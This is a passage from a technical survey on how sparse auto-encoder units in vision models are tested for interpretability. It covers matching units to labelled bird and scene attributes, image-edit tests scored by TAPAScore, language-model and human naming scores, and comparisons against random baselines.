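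El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, go further and need no encoder. Each concept has its own block of ten numbers in the code, which is zero when the concept is absent and takes the same learned values whenever it is present. They tested this on the vectors that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 produces from written prompts, so the results are about controlling a generator rather than explaining a classifier. After training on about 1,500 prompts, they replaced the block for brown hair with the one for blond hair, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they inspected. Some edits also changed other parts of the picture.

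Naming a block after a concept does not determine what the block contains. If every prompt with brown hair also mentioned a hat, training could divide their combined effect between the hair and hat blocks in any proportion without changing the reconstruction. El Harzli and colleagues could limit this problem by writing prompts that combine the concepts in many different ways, but someone studying a bird classifier usually has to work with the combinations of plumage, crest and background in existing photographs.

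## Checking units against labelled attributes and edited images

Image-editing software can now change one attribute of a photograph without changing the others. Klotz and colleagues used such edits to test whether an auto-encoder's units correspond to attributes that people recognise. For each labelled attribute, they used ordinary photographs to find the units that matched it best. They then added the attribute to an image or removed it, and checked whether the matched units switched on or off.

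### Matching neurons to labels

The search builds on an earlier test for single neurons. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the neurons of several convolutional networks with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each neuron, they marked the image positions where its activation was in its highest 0.5%. They then divided the area these positions shared with a labelled concept by the total area the two covered together. They counted a neuron as a detector if this ratio exceeded 0.04 for its best concept. The threshold is low partly because the marked area is small. If the marked positions cover 0.5% of the total image area and a concept covers 5%, the ratio cannot exceed 0.1.

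Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new neuron was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contains the same information, but its neurons matched 80% fewer concepts. Matches therefore depend on the directions used to read a layer as well as on the information in it. Since an auto-encoder learns new directions, its units also need to be checked against labelled concepts.

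### Splitting, absorption and merging

Matching one unit to one label works best when the auto-encoder gives each concept a unit of its own. Three common failures get in the way, and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* illustrates them with examples from language:

- Splitting spreads one concept over several units. A unit for punctuation marks may give way to separate units for full stops, commas and question marks.
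- Absorption leaves gaps in a general unit, which more specific units fill. A unit for female names may stay off for "Lily" because "Lily" has its own unit.
- Merging combines concepts that occur together, so that one unit stands for "red triangle" and none for "red" or "triangle".

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) first described absorption, in the language model Gemma-2-2B. One unit was active on most words that start with S, but on "short" a unit for that word was active instead. The atom of the "short" unit pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but the unit was about five times as active as the general one, so it contributed a similar amount. When the researchers removed that direction from the atom, the "short" unit no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. The model still had the information about the first letter, but the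 auto-encoder had stored it in a different unit, so "short" needed one active unit instead of two.

The plumage example in the previous section has the same gap, because the "red" unit can stay off for a red bird with a crest when the merged unit responds to that bird instead.

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger and sparser dictionaries, but small dictionaries mix features together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when an auto-encoder has too few units, a unit for one feature also picks up part of another that tends to occur with it, because this lowers the reconstruction error. In language models, the effect was much stronger at 4,096 units and below, but it was still present at 65,536.

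Splitting also occurs in vision. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe units trained on DINOv2's patches whose activation maps have holes inside the object they should cover, which other units fill. They point out that an ordinary auto-encoder treats every patch separately, so shuffling the patches would not change its loss. Their version rewards similar codes for neighbouring patches and keeps a separate part of the code for local detail. It recovered planted concepts better in 288 of 300 tests on artificial data, and its units on DINOv2 covered more coherent regions. However, the artificial data followed the same assumption about neighbouring patches, and the new loss partly rewards coherent regions, much as with the part detectors of Zhang and colleagues.

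### Covering an attribute with several units

Klotz and colleagues allow for splitting and absorption by matching each attribute to a small group of units. They call the procedure Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, because it records only whether a unit is on (above zero) or off for each image. It has four steps:

1. Choose the unit that best fits the attribute's labels.
2. Set aside the labelled images that this unit covers.
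3. Choose the unit that best fits the labelled images that remain, and add it to the group. The group is on whenever at least one of its units is on (a logical OR).
4. Repeat until a new unit no longer improves the group's F1 score or the group reaches its maximum size, normally three.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of images with the unit on that have the attribute, and recall, the share of images with the attribute that have the unit on:

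F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose there are six images and only the first three have the attribute, which we can write as 111000.

| | On or off | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 110000 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Unit B | 001001 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| A or B | 111001 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |

The procedure picks unit A and sets aside the first two images. Unit B matches the attribute poorly by itself, but it covers the third image. Adding B raises the group's F1 from 0.80 to 0.86 despite the false alarm on the sixth image, so the procedure keeps it.

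The rule for choosing units also affects the result. If we added a unit C at 111100 and a unit D at 001000 to the dictionary, a search using F1 would select C first, with a score of 0.86. It would then stop, with one false alarm, because C covers every labelled image. Klotz and colleagues recommend F0.5, which gives more weight to precision. A search using F0.5 would select A and then D, which together match the attribute perfectly.

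Combining units with OR works when each unit covers some of the images with the attribute, but not when the attribute requires several units at once. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly" split between a unit for stripes and a unit for bellies. Suppose the stripe unit is 111100, because the fourth bird has stripes on its back, and the belly unit is 111011. Requiring both to be on gives 111000, a perfect match. With OR, the group would be on for all six images, so the procedure would keep only the stripe unit. (The paper's formula for the overall score prints AND, but its algorithm and explanation use OR.)

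The step-by-step search still works much better than taking the units with the highest individual scores, which are often near-duplicates. In Matryoshka auto-encoders trained on everyday scenes, groups of ten units chosen by the search scored 0.34 when the auto-encoder had 256 units and 0.40 when it had 2,048. The ten units with the highest individual scores reached only 0.08 and 0.16 as groups. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 units per group in one test on CUB, half of the attributes needed five or fewer.

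Recording only whether a unit is on or off discards the strength of its activation. Klotz and colleagues chose this because they consider a unit poorly separated if it represents different concepts at different strengths. A similar search that used the strengths did little better on CUB with a trained auto-encoder than with an untrained one.

A large dictionary can also match labels by chance. Six images allow only 64 on-off patterns, so 4,096 units that switched on at random half the time would almost certainly include a perfect match for any attribute. With thousands of images, perfect chance matches are very unlikely, but untrained auto-encoders still scored higher the more units they had. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained auto-encoder of the same size when they compare dictionary sizes.

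### Changing one attribute at a time

Even a good match with the labels can be misleading, because a unit that recognises blue jays will partly match "blue crown" even if it does not depend on the crown. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) found this problem in concept bottleneck models, which predict labelled attributes and then use them to predict the class. For an artificial picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown, one such model predicted exactly the attributes of an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown.

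SUB consists of 38,400 generated pictures of 33 CUB species with unusual attributes, but it does not show the same bird before and after a change. Klotz and colleagues made before-and-after pairs for the same species in a dataset called synCUB. They gave the image generator Flux2 a CUB photograph, a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and an instruction to change nothing else. An edit that turns a solid breast into a spotted one, for example, removes one attribute and adds another.

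A second dataset, synCOCO, is based on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Flux2 edited the scenes by removing every object of one kind, such as the umbrellas. Klotz and colleagues did not add objects, because the results would often have looked unrealistic.

To find failed edits, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the labels and flagged every pair where it got the changed attribute or object wrong in either image. Four of them then reviewed pairs by eye. They later judged 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs from each dataset without knowing which had been flagged.

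| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects changed | 43 | 79 |
| Pairs flagged | 54% | 72% |
| Human review | Flagged pairs | Every pair kept |
| Flagged pairs rejected in blind check | 20.7% | 41.3% |
| Unflagged pairs rejected in blind check | 10.7% | 32.7% |

The high rejection rates for synCOCO matter less because a person approved every pair in the final dataset. In synCUB, nobody routinely reviewed the unflagged pairs, so about one in ten of them is probably faulty. The error rate among the flagged pairs may be even higher, because the original review removed only 130 of them, about 8%, while the blind check rejected 20.7%.

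The score for these edits is the Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore. For each pair, the group matched to an attribute has the value 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off:

δ = value after the edit − value before the edit

TAPAScore = average δ for added attributes − average δ for removed attributes

Suppose ten edits each turn a solid breast into a spotted one. The "spotted" group switches on in six pairs, switches off in one and stays the same in three, so its average is 0.5. The "solid" group switches off in four pairs and stays the same in six, so its average is −0.4. The TAPAScore is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB but only 1 on synCOCO, where the edits add nothing. Random switching should give a score near zero on both, because changes in the two directions cancel out.

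### Scores for auto-encoders that have learned nothing

Klotz and colleagues trained TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU auto-encoders on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, one vector per image. The auto-encoders had 128 to 4,096 units, and all except the JumpReLU ones had a limit of 32 active units, the average number of attributes labelled in a CUB photograph.

They also scored an untrained TopK auto-encoder and a set of random activations on CLIP. A useful measure of interpretability should give both of these clearly lower scores than the trained auto-encoders. The matching score dropped sharply in both cases, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero.

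Three existing measures failed this check on at least one dataset. The Monosemanticity Score, described in the next section, hardly distinguished trained auto-encoders from the other two cases. The Feature Monosemanticity Score, which measures how well a predictor can relate units to attributes, had the same problem on CUB but not on COCO. CKNNA, which measures whether images with similar CLIP vectors also have similar codes, was higher for the untrained auto-encoder than for the trained ones. This makes sense because random weights can keep similar images together without separating any concepts.

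The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two monosemanticity scores. They were designed to judge individual units, but Klotz and colleagues averaged them over the whole auto-encoder, which could hide a minority of good units.

### Larger dictionaries and weaker responses

The table summarises how dictionary size affected the results with CLIP.

| Auto-encoder | Best size for matching CUB labels | Response to synCUB edits | Response to synCOCO edits |
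|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls at large sizes |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Follows the label match | Falls at large sizes |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Follows the label match | Best at 2,048, but lower overall |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |

The TopK results on CUB show why matching labels is not enough. As the dictionary grew to 2,048 units, its groups matched the labels better but responded less to edits, possibly because larger dictionaries have more units for particular species. Three such units could cover most birds with a cone-shaped bill but might all stay on when an edit changed only the bill.

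Across all types and sizes, auto-encoders that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to edits on synCUB. On synCOCO, the two scores were almost uncorrelated for groups of units and negatively correlated for single units. Klotz and colleagues conclude that moderate dictionary sizes offer the best compromise between the two tests. Similarly, a TopK auto-encoder with 1,024 units worked best overall when limited to 16 or 32 active units.

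This advice may not carry over to other settings. CUB's training set has only about 6,000 photographs, so an auto-encoder with 4,096 units has fewer than two training vectors per unit, compared with about 4,000 per unit for Stevens and colleagues. Reconstruction error on CUB test photographs rose with dictionary size for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which suggests overfitting. On COCO the error fell, but larger dictionaries still responded less to edits in most cases, so overfitting is not the whole explanation. The encoder also matters, since with DINOv2 the declines were milder and Matryoshka responded best to synCUB edits at the largest sizes.

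The limit of three units per group may also put large dictionaries at a disadvantage. If an auto-encoder splits an attribute among ten units, a group of three will miss many of the images. A "moderate" size can also be quite small here. The CLIP model's vectors have at least 768 entries, so an auto-encoder with 256 or 512 units has a narrow code, and the mixing described in *Feature Hedging* could be a problem.

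Klotz and colleagues compared the units with a supervised probe trained on the labels to predict each attribute directly from the encoder's vector. On CUB, every type of auto-encoder matched the labels much worse than the probe did. So small groups of units do not isolate much of the information about the attributes in CLIP's vectors. The auto-encoder may have failed to separate attributes that CLIP represents separately, or the probe, like the encoder in Concept-SAE, may have built some of the attributes itself.

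### Side effects of the edits

To check for side effects, Klotz and colleagues measured how often an edit switched the groups for attributes it was not supposed to change. This happened in 21% of cases on average on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO. They consider these figures low, though the synCUB figure is about one in five. Some of these changes may be legitimate. For example, if "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" share a unit for yellow, an edit to the crown can switch both groups. Others may come from Flux2, which can alter the texture of nearby feathers or the sharpness of the whole picture.

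If edits generally tended to switch groups off, the effect would largely cancel out on synCUB, because the score subtracts the average for removed attributes from the average for added ones. On synCOCO, it would raise the score, since every edit is a removal. We can't tell from the side-effect figures whether edits have this tendency, because the figures don't separate groups switching on from groups switching off. A useful control would be to have Flux2 redraw each photograph without changing any attribute and measure how many groups switch.

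### Missing labels and class decisions

Matching can find only labelled attributes, and errors in the labels affect both tests. For several attributes, Klotz and colleagues examined the four images that most strongly activated the attribute's group. For "orange upperparts", three of the four birds were orange underneath instead, so the group seems to represent the colour but not its position. For "striped breast", the images fitted the description, but some of the labels were doubtful. None of the images for "purple underparts", which are rare in CUB, showed the attribute.

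Units without a matching label are harder to judge. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some represent backgrounds or simple visual features that are important to the encoder. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, note that many units are hard to describe. They also show that two units can be active on almost the same regions while one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. A label for the pattern would match both. They work in the opposite direction from synCUB by changing a unit, turning the altered patch vectors back into an image and looking for what has changed. This needs no list of attributes, but the decoder may add details of its own, as in the Heidelberg group's pictures.

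CLIP and DINOv2 have no output layer here, so neither the matching score nor TAPAScore involves a class decision. Klotz and colleagues propose changing the matched units to see whether this controls the predictions of an attribute classifier. With a species classifier, researchers could also combine image edits with changes to the units. They would look for edits where adding spots to a bird's breast activates the "spotted" group of units and changes the species label. They would then restore those units to their earlier values while keeping the edited image, and check whether the original label returns.

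## Asking people and language models what a unit means

Klotz and colleagues could match units only to attributes that somebody had already labelled. In another approach, a person or a language model looks at the images that activate a unit, names what they have in common, and then has to show that the name is right. Researchers at OpenAI introduced a test of such names in 2023 for neurons in language models, and Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images in September 2026.

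### Testing a name by prediction

If a name is right, someone who knows only the name should be able to predict where the unit is active. The Autointerpretability Score measures this in four steps:

1. Divide each image into a 4-by-4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA 1.5, describe the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 patches.
2. Take the ten images with the highest average activation. Show a language model the captions from five of them, with the unit's activation on each patch from 0 to 10, and ask for the common concept in one sentence.
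3. Give a language model this sentence and the captions from ten other images (the remaining five and five random ones), and ask it to predict the activation on every patch.
4. Calculate the correlation between the 160 predictions and the true activations.

With t for a true activation, p for a predicted one and bars for averages, the score is

r = Σ(t − t̄)(p − p̄) / √( Σ(t − t̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)² )

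A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Chiaburu and colleagues used Google's Gemma models for both naming and predicting. For one unit, trained on DINOv2's vectors for CUB photographs, Gemma's explanation was water surfaces with ripples, waves and reflections. Suppose the test for this "water" unit had only five patches:

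| Caption | True activation | Prediction | Prediction if the second caption omits water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark water with ripples | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Calm blue-grey water | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Feathers next to water | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Brown feathers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch against the sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first set of predictions has a correlation of 0.95 with the true activations. If the captioning model describes the second patch only as a "smooth blue-grey surface", the language model gets no indication of water there, and the correlation falls to 0.82 even though the unit and its name are the same.

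As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions between patches for one auto-encoder. The average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe. Using a larger language model made little difference, which suggests that the captions or the units limit the score. Gemma 4 scored 0.33 with 4 billion parameters, 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion.

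An incomplete name can also score highly. In one printed example, Gemma named a unit "green vegetation", and the name scored 0.76. But among the captions Gemma used to find this name, one for a patch of cloudy blue sky had an activation of 6, higher than the 5 for a grassy field. Half of the test images are random ones on which the unit is usually much less active, so even a rough name can score well by separating them from the other half.

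### A survey about branches and water

Chiaburu and colleagues also gave the task to people, using the water unit and one for tree branches. The participants saw image patches instead of captions, and rated activations as low, medium or high. They named each unit from five images and then predicted its activations on ten others. This took about 25 minutes on average.

The researchers kept 16 of the 21 participants. On average, they scored 0.63 for water and 0.51 for branches, while Gemma scored 0.88 and 0.66. The units were completely inactive on six of the 20 test images, where a correlation cannot be calculated. On the remaining 14 images, Gemma's scores and the average human scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

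That interval allows anything from a weak relation to a strong one. The comparison is also between images, whereas the score is meant to separate readable units from unreadable ones. Two units are too few to test that, and both were easy to recognise. The five excluded participants had given either no explanation or a very vague one, such as "I don't know", for both units. Excluding them makes the predictions easier to analyse, but a survey of readability should also count failures to find a meaning.

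Even the people who remained described the units differently. For the water unit, some wrote "water" and one wrote about the animal's surroundings. Answers varied similarly in the 2018 naming study of the XNN's bird units.

### The Monosemanticity Score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no names. It measures whether the images that activate a unit look alike to a separate image encoder, usually DINOv2. For each unit, they rescale the activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Then, over all pairs of different images i and j,

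Monosemanticity Score = Σ a_i a_j s_ij / Σ a_i a_j

where a_i is the rescaled activation on image i and s_ij is the cosine between the encoder's vectors for the two images. Pairs that both activate the unit strongly count most.

Suppose three images have activations of 1, 1 and 0.5. The first two have a similarity of 0.8, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The weighted similarities add up to 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, the weights add up to 2, and the score is 0.5. Adding 97 images that do not activate the unit does not change the score, because every pair that includes one of them has a weight of zero.

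Pach and colleagues compared the score with human judgment by asking 71 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a total of 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 most activating images for two units, or for two of the encoder's own neurons, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and their majority answer agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement rose from 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8.

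This test is much larger than the survey about branches and water, but the researchers spread the questions over the whole range of differences, while most pairs of units are fairly close. In the April 2025 preprint of the paper, units in one typical auto-encoder averaged 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so two random units would differ by about 0.2. For differences of that size, the preprint reports agreement of roughly two thirds.

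The question is also about similarity, which is not the same as having a recognisable meaning. The encoder compares whole images, so the score favours units for whole objects or scenes. One of the highest-scoring units responds to close-up photographs of koalas. A unit for stripes that responded to zebras, shirts and awnings would score lower, even if everyone could name it. A unit active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The scale of the scores also depends on the encoder. CLIP's neurons average 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model.

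Researchers use the score to choose between auto-encoders, although Klotz and colleagues found that its average barely differs between trained and untrained ones. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) uses the score as its main measure of two new penalties for TopK auto-encoders. One penalty shrinks the activations that TopK is about to discard, to encourage each unit to be active only where it is among the strongest. This penalty raised the average score in all 18 combinations of encoder, dataset and k, with almost no change in reconstruction. The average rose from 0.35 to 0.47 for one vision transformer on ImageNet, but only from 0.586 to 0.594 for the SigLIP2 encoder.

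Jacquier and colleagues chose the penalty strength that most increased this score on separate validation images, so some improvement was to be expected. They checked the result with class purity, the share of images activating a unit that belong to its most common class. For the same vision transformer, this rose from 0.24 to 0.38. But class purity also favours units that stand for whole classes, so neither measure shows that the units got better at representing beaks or stripes. A user study would have been a more independent check.

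### Good reconstruction, unpredictable units

Chiaburu and colleagues compared such scores with the properties that the linear representation hypothesis leads researchers to expect of a dictionary. For a layer with p neurons and an auto-encoder with m units, the formal version is

x ≈ b + Σ z_k d_k

under three conditions:

- There are many atoms: m is much larger than p.
- The atoms are nearly perpendicular: each has length 1, and |d_k · d_l| ≤ δ for every pair of different atoms, where δ is small.
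- Few units are active: at most K entries of z differ from zero, where K is much smaller than m.

The hypothesis also requires the directions to match human concepts, which these conditions do not guarantee.

The experiment covered 27 configurations: three types of auto-encoder, three encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer) and three sets of photographs (CUB, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101). Every auto-encoder had 12,288 units. The "vanilla" type used a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The matching pursuit type chooses one atom at a time, subtracts its contribution from the vector and repeats this 100 times. The table gives averages over the nine configurations for each type, except in the last column, which gives the range of cosines between the two most similar atoms.

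| Type | Units active | R² | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity | Most similar atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.040 | 0.21–0.31 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.75–1.00 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.84–0.99 |

An auto-encoder can reconstruct its input well even if a language model predicts its units' activations poorly from their names. Across the 27 configurations, R², the share of variance that the auto-encoder rebuilds, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, while the average autointerpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A TopK auto-encoder trained on SigLIP's vectors for ImageNet rebuilt 97% of the variance, but its units had an average score of 0.06.

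The two interpretability scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any standard measure. Chiaburu and colleagues counted a correlation as strong if it was 0.6 or more in either direction. The only strong correlations were between three properties of the auto-encoders: the share of active units, the similarity of the closest atoms, and the distance of the atoms from real activation vectors. Auto-encoders with fewer active units tended to have more similar atoms, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can verify that a vision auto-encoder is interpretable.

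The experiment is a weak test of the hypothesis, because no type of auto-encoder met all three conditions. The vanilla type used about 6,100 active units at once to describe a vector of 384 or 768 numbers, and the TopK type used about 2,460. The vanilla encoder centres each unit's values around zero before applying the ReLU, which leaves about half of them positive. The L1 penalty was 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the usual values the paper cites, and evidently too weak to change this. The matching pursuit type was sparse, but it had pairs of nearly identical atoms.

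The vanilla type's atoms are nearly perpendicular, but training may not be the cause here either. The cosine between its two most similar atoms was the same to four decimal places on all three datasets and close to what random directions would give, so at least those two atoms probably kept their initial directions.

The lack of agreement between the two interpretability scores is also less informative than it seems. Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the Monosemanticity Score with the formula printed in the preprint, which divides by the number of image pairs instead of by the total weight. In the example with 100 images, this turns a score of 0.5 into 1/4,950, or about 0.0002. A unit active on 1% of the images can score at most about 0.0001, however similar those images are. This formula therefore gives units higher scores for being active often, and the averages in the table are in the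 same order as the shares of active units. The preprint reports scores of up to 1.00, which are practically impossible under its printed formula, so Pach and colleagues probably already used the later formula for the preprint.

A second problem is that similarity scores for different encoders are not comparable. Chiaburu and colleagues measured similarity with the vision transformer for DINOv2's units, SigLIP for the vision transformer's and DINOv2 for SigLIP's, and the scale depends heavily on which encoder is used for the comparison. The correlations over the 27 configurations combine all these scores.

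Scores can disagree even when they are all correct. The autointerpretability score covered only the 200 units with the highest average activity, which may favour common things such as backgrounds. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that finding the best unit for each concept and finding the best concept for each unit can produce different pairs. For example, if a unit responds only to ducks on water, "water" fits all the images that activate it most. But the unit would be a poor detector of water, because it is inactive on an empty lake.

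An average score near zero can also result from positive and negative correlations cancelling out. For one TopK auto-encoder, the average was 0.02, but 43% of the units had a correlation significantly different from zero. Many of these correlations were probably negative, which would mean the language model predicted activity in the wrong places. This could happen with units like the "Elsewhere" units in DINOv2, which depend on an animal but are active on the background around it.

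Chiaburu and colleagues also compared units with DINOv2's own neurons on the CUB photographs. At the final layer, the vanilla auto-encoder's units had a modestly higher average autointerpretability score than the neurons (0.35 against 0.28). The neurons had the higher Monosemanticity Score (0.060 against 0.050), but the preprint's formula would favour them because their rescaled activations are above zero on nearly every image.

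### User studies with more units

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had 38 volunteers rate a random sample of units instead of a few selected ones. *FaCT* builds auto-encoders into ImageNet classifiers made of B-cos layers. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of its input, with weights that depend on the image, so the values in a unit's heat map add up exactly to its activation. For each unit or neuron, the volunteers saw the ten images that most activated it and rated how interpretable it was on a five-point scale. They rated 100 units from early layers, 100 from late layers and 60 of the classifiers' own neurons. The units scored far higher than the neurons in both early and late layers.

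The volunteers saw some units with heat maps and others without, and the researchers swapped these conditions between groups. Heat maps raised the ratings of early-layer units by about half a point on average, and by 2.5 points for a unit that responds to upward-facing curves. But the graph of this effect includes only units that scored 2.5 or less without heat maps. Some of those scores were probably low by chance and would have risen with a new group of raters even without heat maps.

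A rating measures whether people feel they can see a meaning in a unit. They don't have to predict anything, so a confident but wrong interpretation counts as much as a correct one.

Benou and Riklin Raviv tested specific names for units with 32 participants. An existing method, CLIP-Dissect, uses CLIP to score how well each word matches each whole image, then names a unit with the word whose scores best follow the unit's activation. Because it scores whole images, it might call a unit for licence plates "car". Benou and Riklin Raviv's version compares words with individual patches. For 15 units that the two methods named differently, they showed participants the five images that activated the unit most, with the active regions marked. Participants chose between the two names, a random name and "none of the above", and preferred the patch-based names overall.

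This is good evidence that naming should consider location, but the units were chosen because the methods disagreed, so the result is weak evidence of how well either method names a typical unit. Automatic names can also miss the meaning altogether. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied CLIP-Dissect to units involved in recognising ball games, it gave sensible names such as "balls" and "jerseys", but it named a unit that responded to players' limbs "flexible". Each of these names was already the best of three suggestions for its unit.

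### Nameable units and useful units

None of these names or ratings depends on what a classifier does with a unit. *FaCT* tests that separately by deleting units in order of their contribution to the class score. Accuracy fell faster in this order than in orders based on older measures of importance. At one middle layer, accuracy dropped sharply after the deletion of a few units that contribute to every decision. People may struggle to name such units despite their importance, because the units' images need not have anything in particular in common.

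Unit names and contributions are most useful together. One of the classifiers mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball. The units for balls and jerseys contributed to both scores, which shows that they took part in the confusion, and their names make it understandable. This explanation applies to the classifier with the auto-encoder built in, whose later layers receive only the rebuilt vectors and whose accuracy was up to three percentage points lower than the original's.

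Changing a readable unit can also have a broader effect than its name suggests, or no clear effect. Pach and colleagues changed units in the image encoder of LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. Raising a unit for golden retrievers could make LLaVA write about any kind of dog. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model may not distinguish such fine categories. Some other readable units had no clear effect. Across 100 units, the intended concept appeared in 48.7% of the answers.

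Chiaburu and colleagues did not add an output layer to their encoders, so their scores cannot show whether any unit affects a label. Gemma's 0.88 for the water unit is good evidence that DINOv2's vectors carry information about water. A bird classifier built on DINOv2 might use that information to tell ducks from sparrows, or it might rely on bill shape. Setting the water unit to zero and comparing the labels for ducks on water with those for ducks on land would help show which it uses.

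## Comparing trained auto-encoders with random ones

Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled captions between patches, and Klotz and colleagues scored an untrained auto-encoder. Both were null tests, in which researchers remove the thing a score should measure and then calculate the score again. If the score stays high, it is not evidence that the thing was there.

Suppose 80% of a trained auto-encoder's units get a high interpretability score. If only 5% of units score high after what was learned is removed, a high score makes the odds that a unit reflects something learned about 16 times as high (80/5). If 75% still score high, the odds become only about 1.07 times as high (80/75), and the score provides almost no evidence.

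*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested a great many places without correcting for chance matches. Searching thousands of units for one that matches "striped belly" could also produce a match by chance.

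The paper acknowledges that beating a random auto-encoder is still a weak test, because several incompatible explanations can all pass it. In the plumage example, the units "crest" and "red with a crest" could both score far above random units.

### What researchers can remove

Researchers can randomise the auto-encoder, randomise the classifier or leave the classifier out altogether.

A random auto-encoder represents a trained classifier's activation vectors using directions that were not fitted to the classifier. Comparing it with a trained auto-encoder shows how much of a score depends on training the auto-encoder. The comparison can't show where interpretable structure comes from, because the activation vectors still reflect what the classifier has learned.

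In the random-classifier control, researchers train the auto-encoder as usual, but on a classifier with random weights. This classifier has learned nothing about beaks or stripes, so any readable units must come from the photographs, the classifier's design or the auto-encoder. Zhang and colleagues did not run this control on their explainer.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made a similar comparison for heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a classifier's weights with random ones, in the whole network or in selected layers, and compared the heat maps before and after. Some kinds of heat map still looked plausible, so a plausible appearance was not evidence that they showed what the classifier had learned.

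Later papers found problems with the test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's activity unchanged, so a good heat map should still partly resemble the original. A heat map can also pass the test just by being noisy. The choice of layers matters even more for auto-encoders, because an auto-encoder that only rebuilds one layer would learn exactly the same units if researchers randomised the layers above it. They have to randomise the layers that produce its input.

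*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result also depends on the images. Its test images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation had done badly in the 2018 tests, but on these images it gave clearly different heat maps for trained and random networks.

The most drastic removal is to leave out the classifier. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a sparse code on patches of natural photographs. Their training goal had the same two parts as a sparse auto-encoder's loss, but the input was pixels. The resulting atoms were short edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale, much like the patterns that excite certain cells in the mammalian visual cortex. The Naples group's dictionary of pen strokes also came from images alone.

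An auto-encoder may find edge units in an early layer only because edges are common in photographs. The classifier may well have edge detectors, since they are useful for recognising objects. But the auto-encoder would probably find edges even if the classifier had no edge detectors, so finding them is weak evidence that it does.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Because nobody knows the correct units of a real network in advance, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features, and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The auto-encoders had 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data.

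When every feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka auto-encoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, three of the 3,200 features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its strict limit on each vector.

An auto-encoder can reconstruct vectors well without recovering the true features, because 3,200 directions are very crowded in 100 dimensions. Many different sets of 20 atoms can be combined to approximate any given vector, including sets that contain no true feature.

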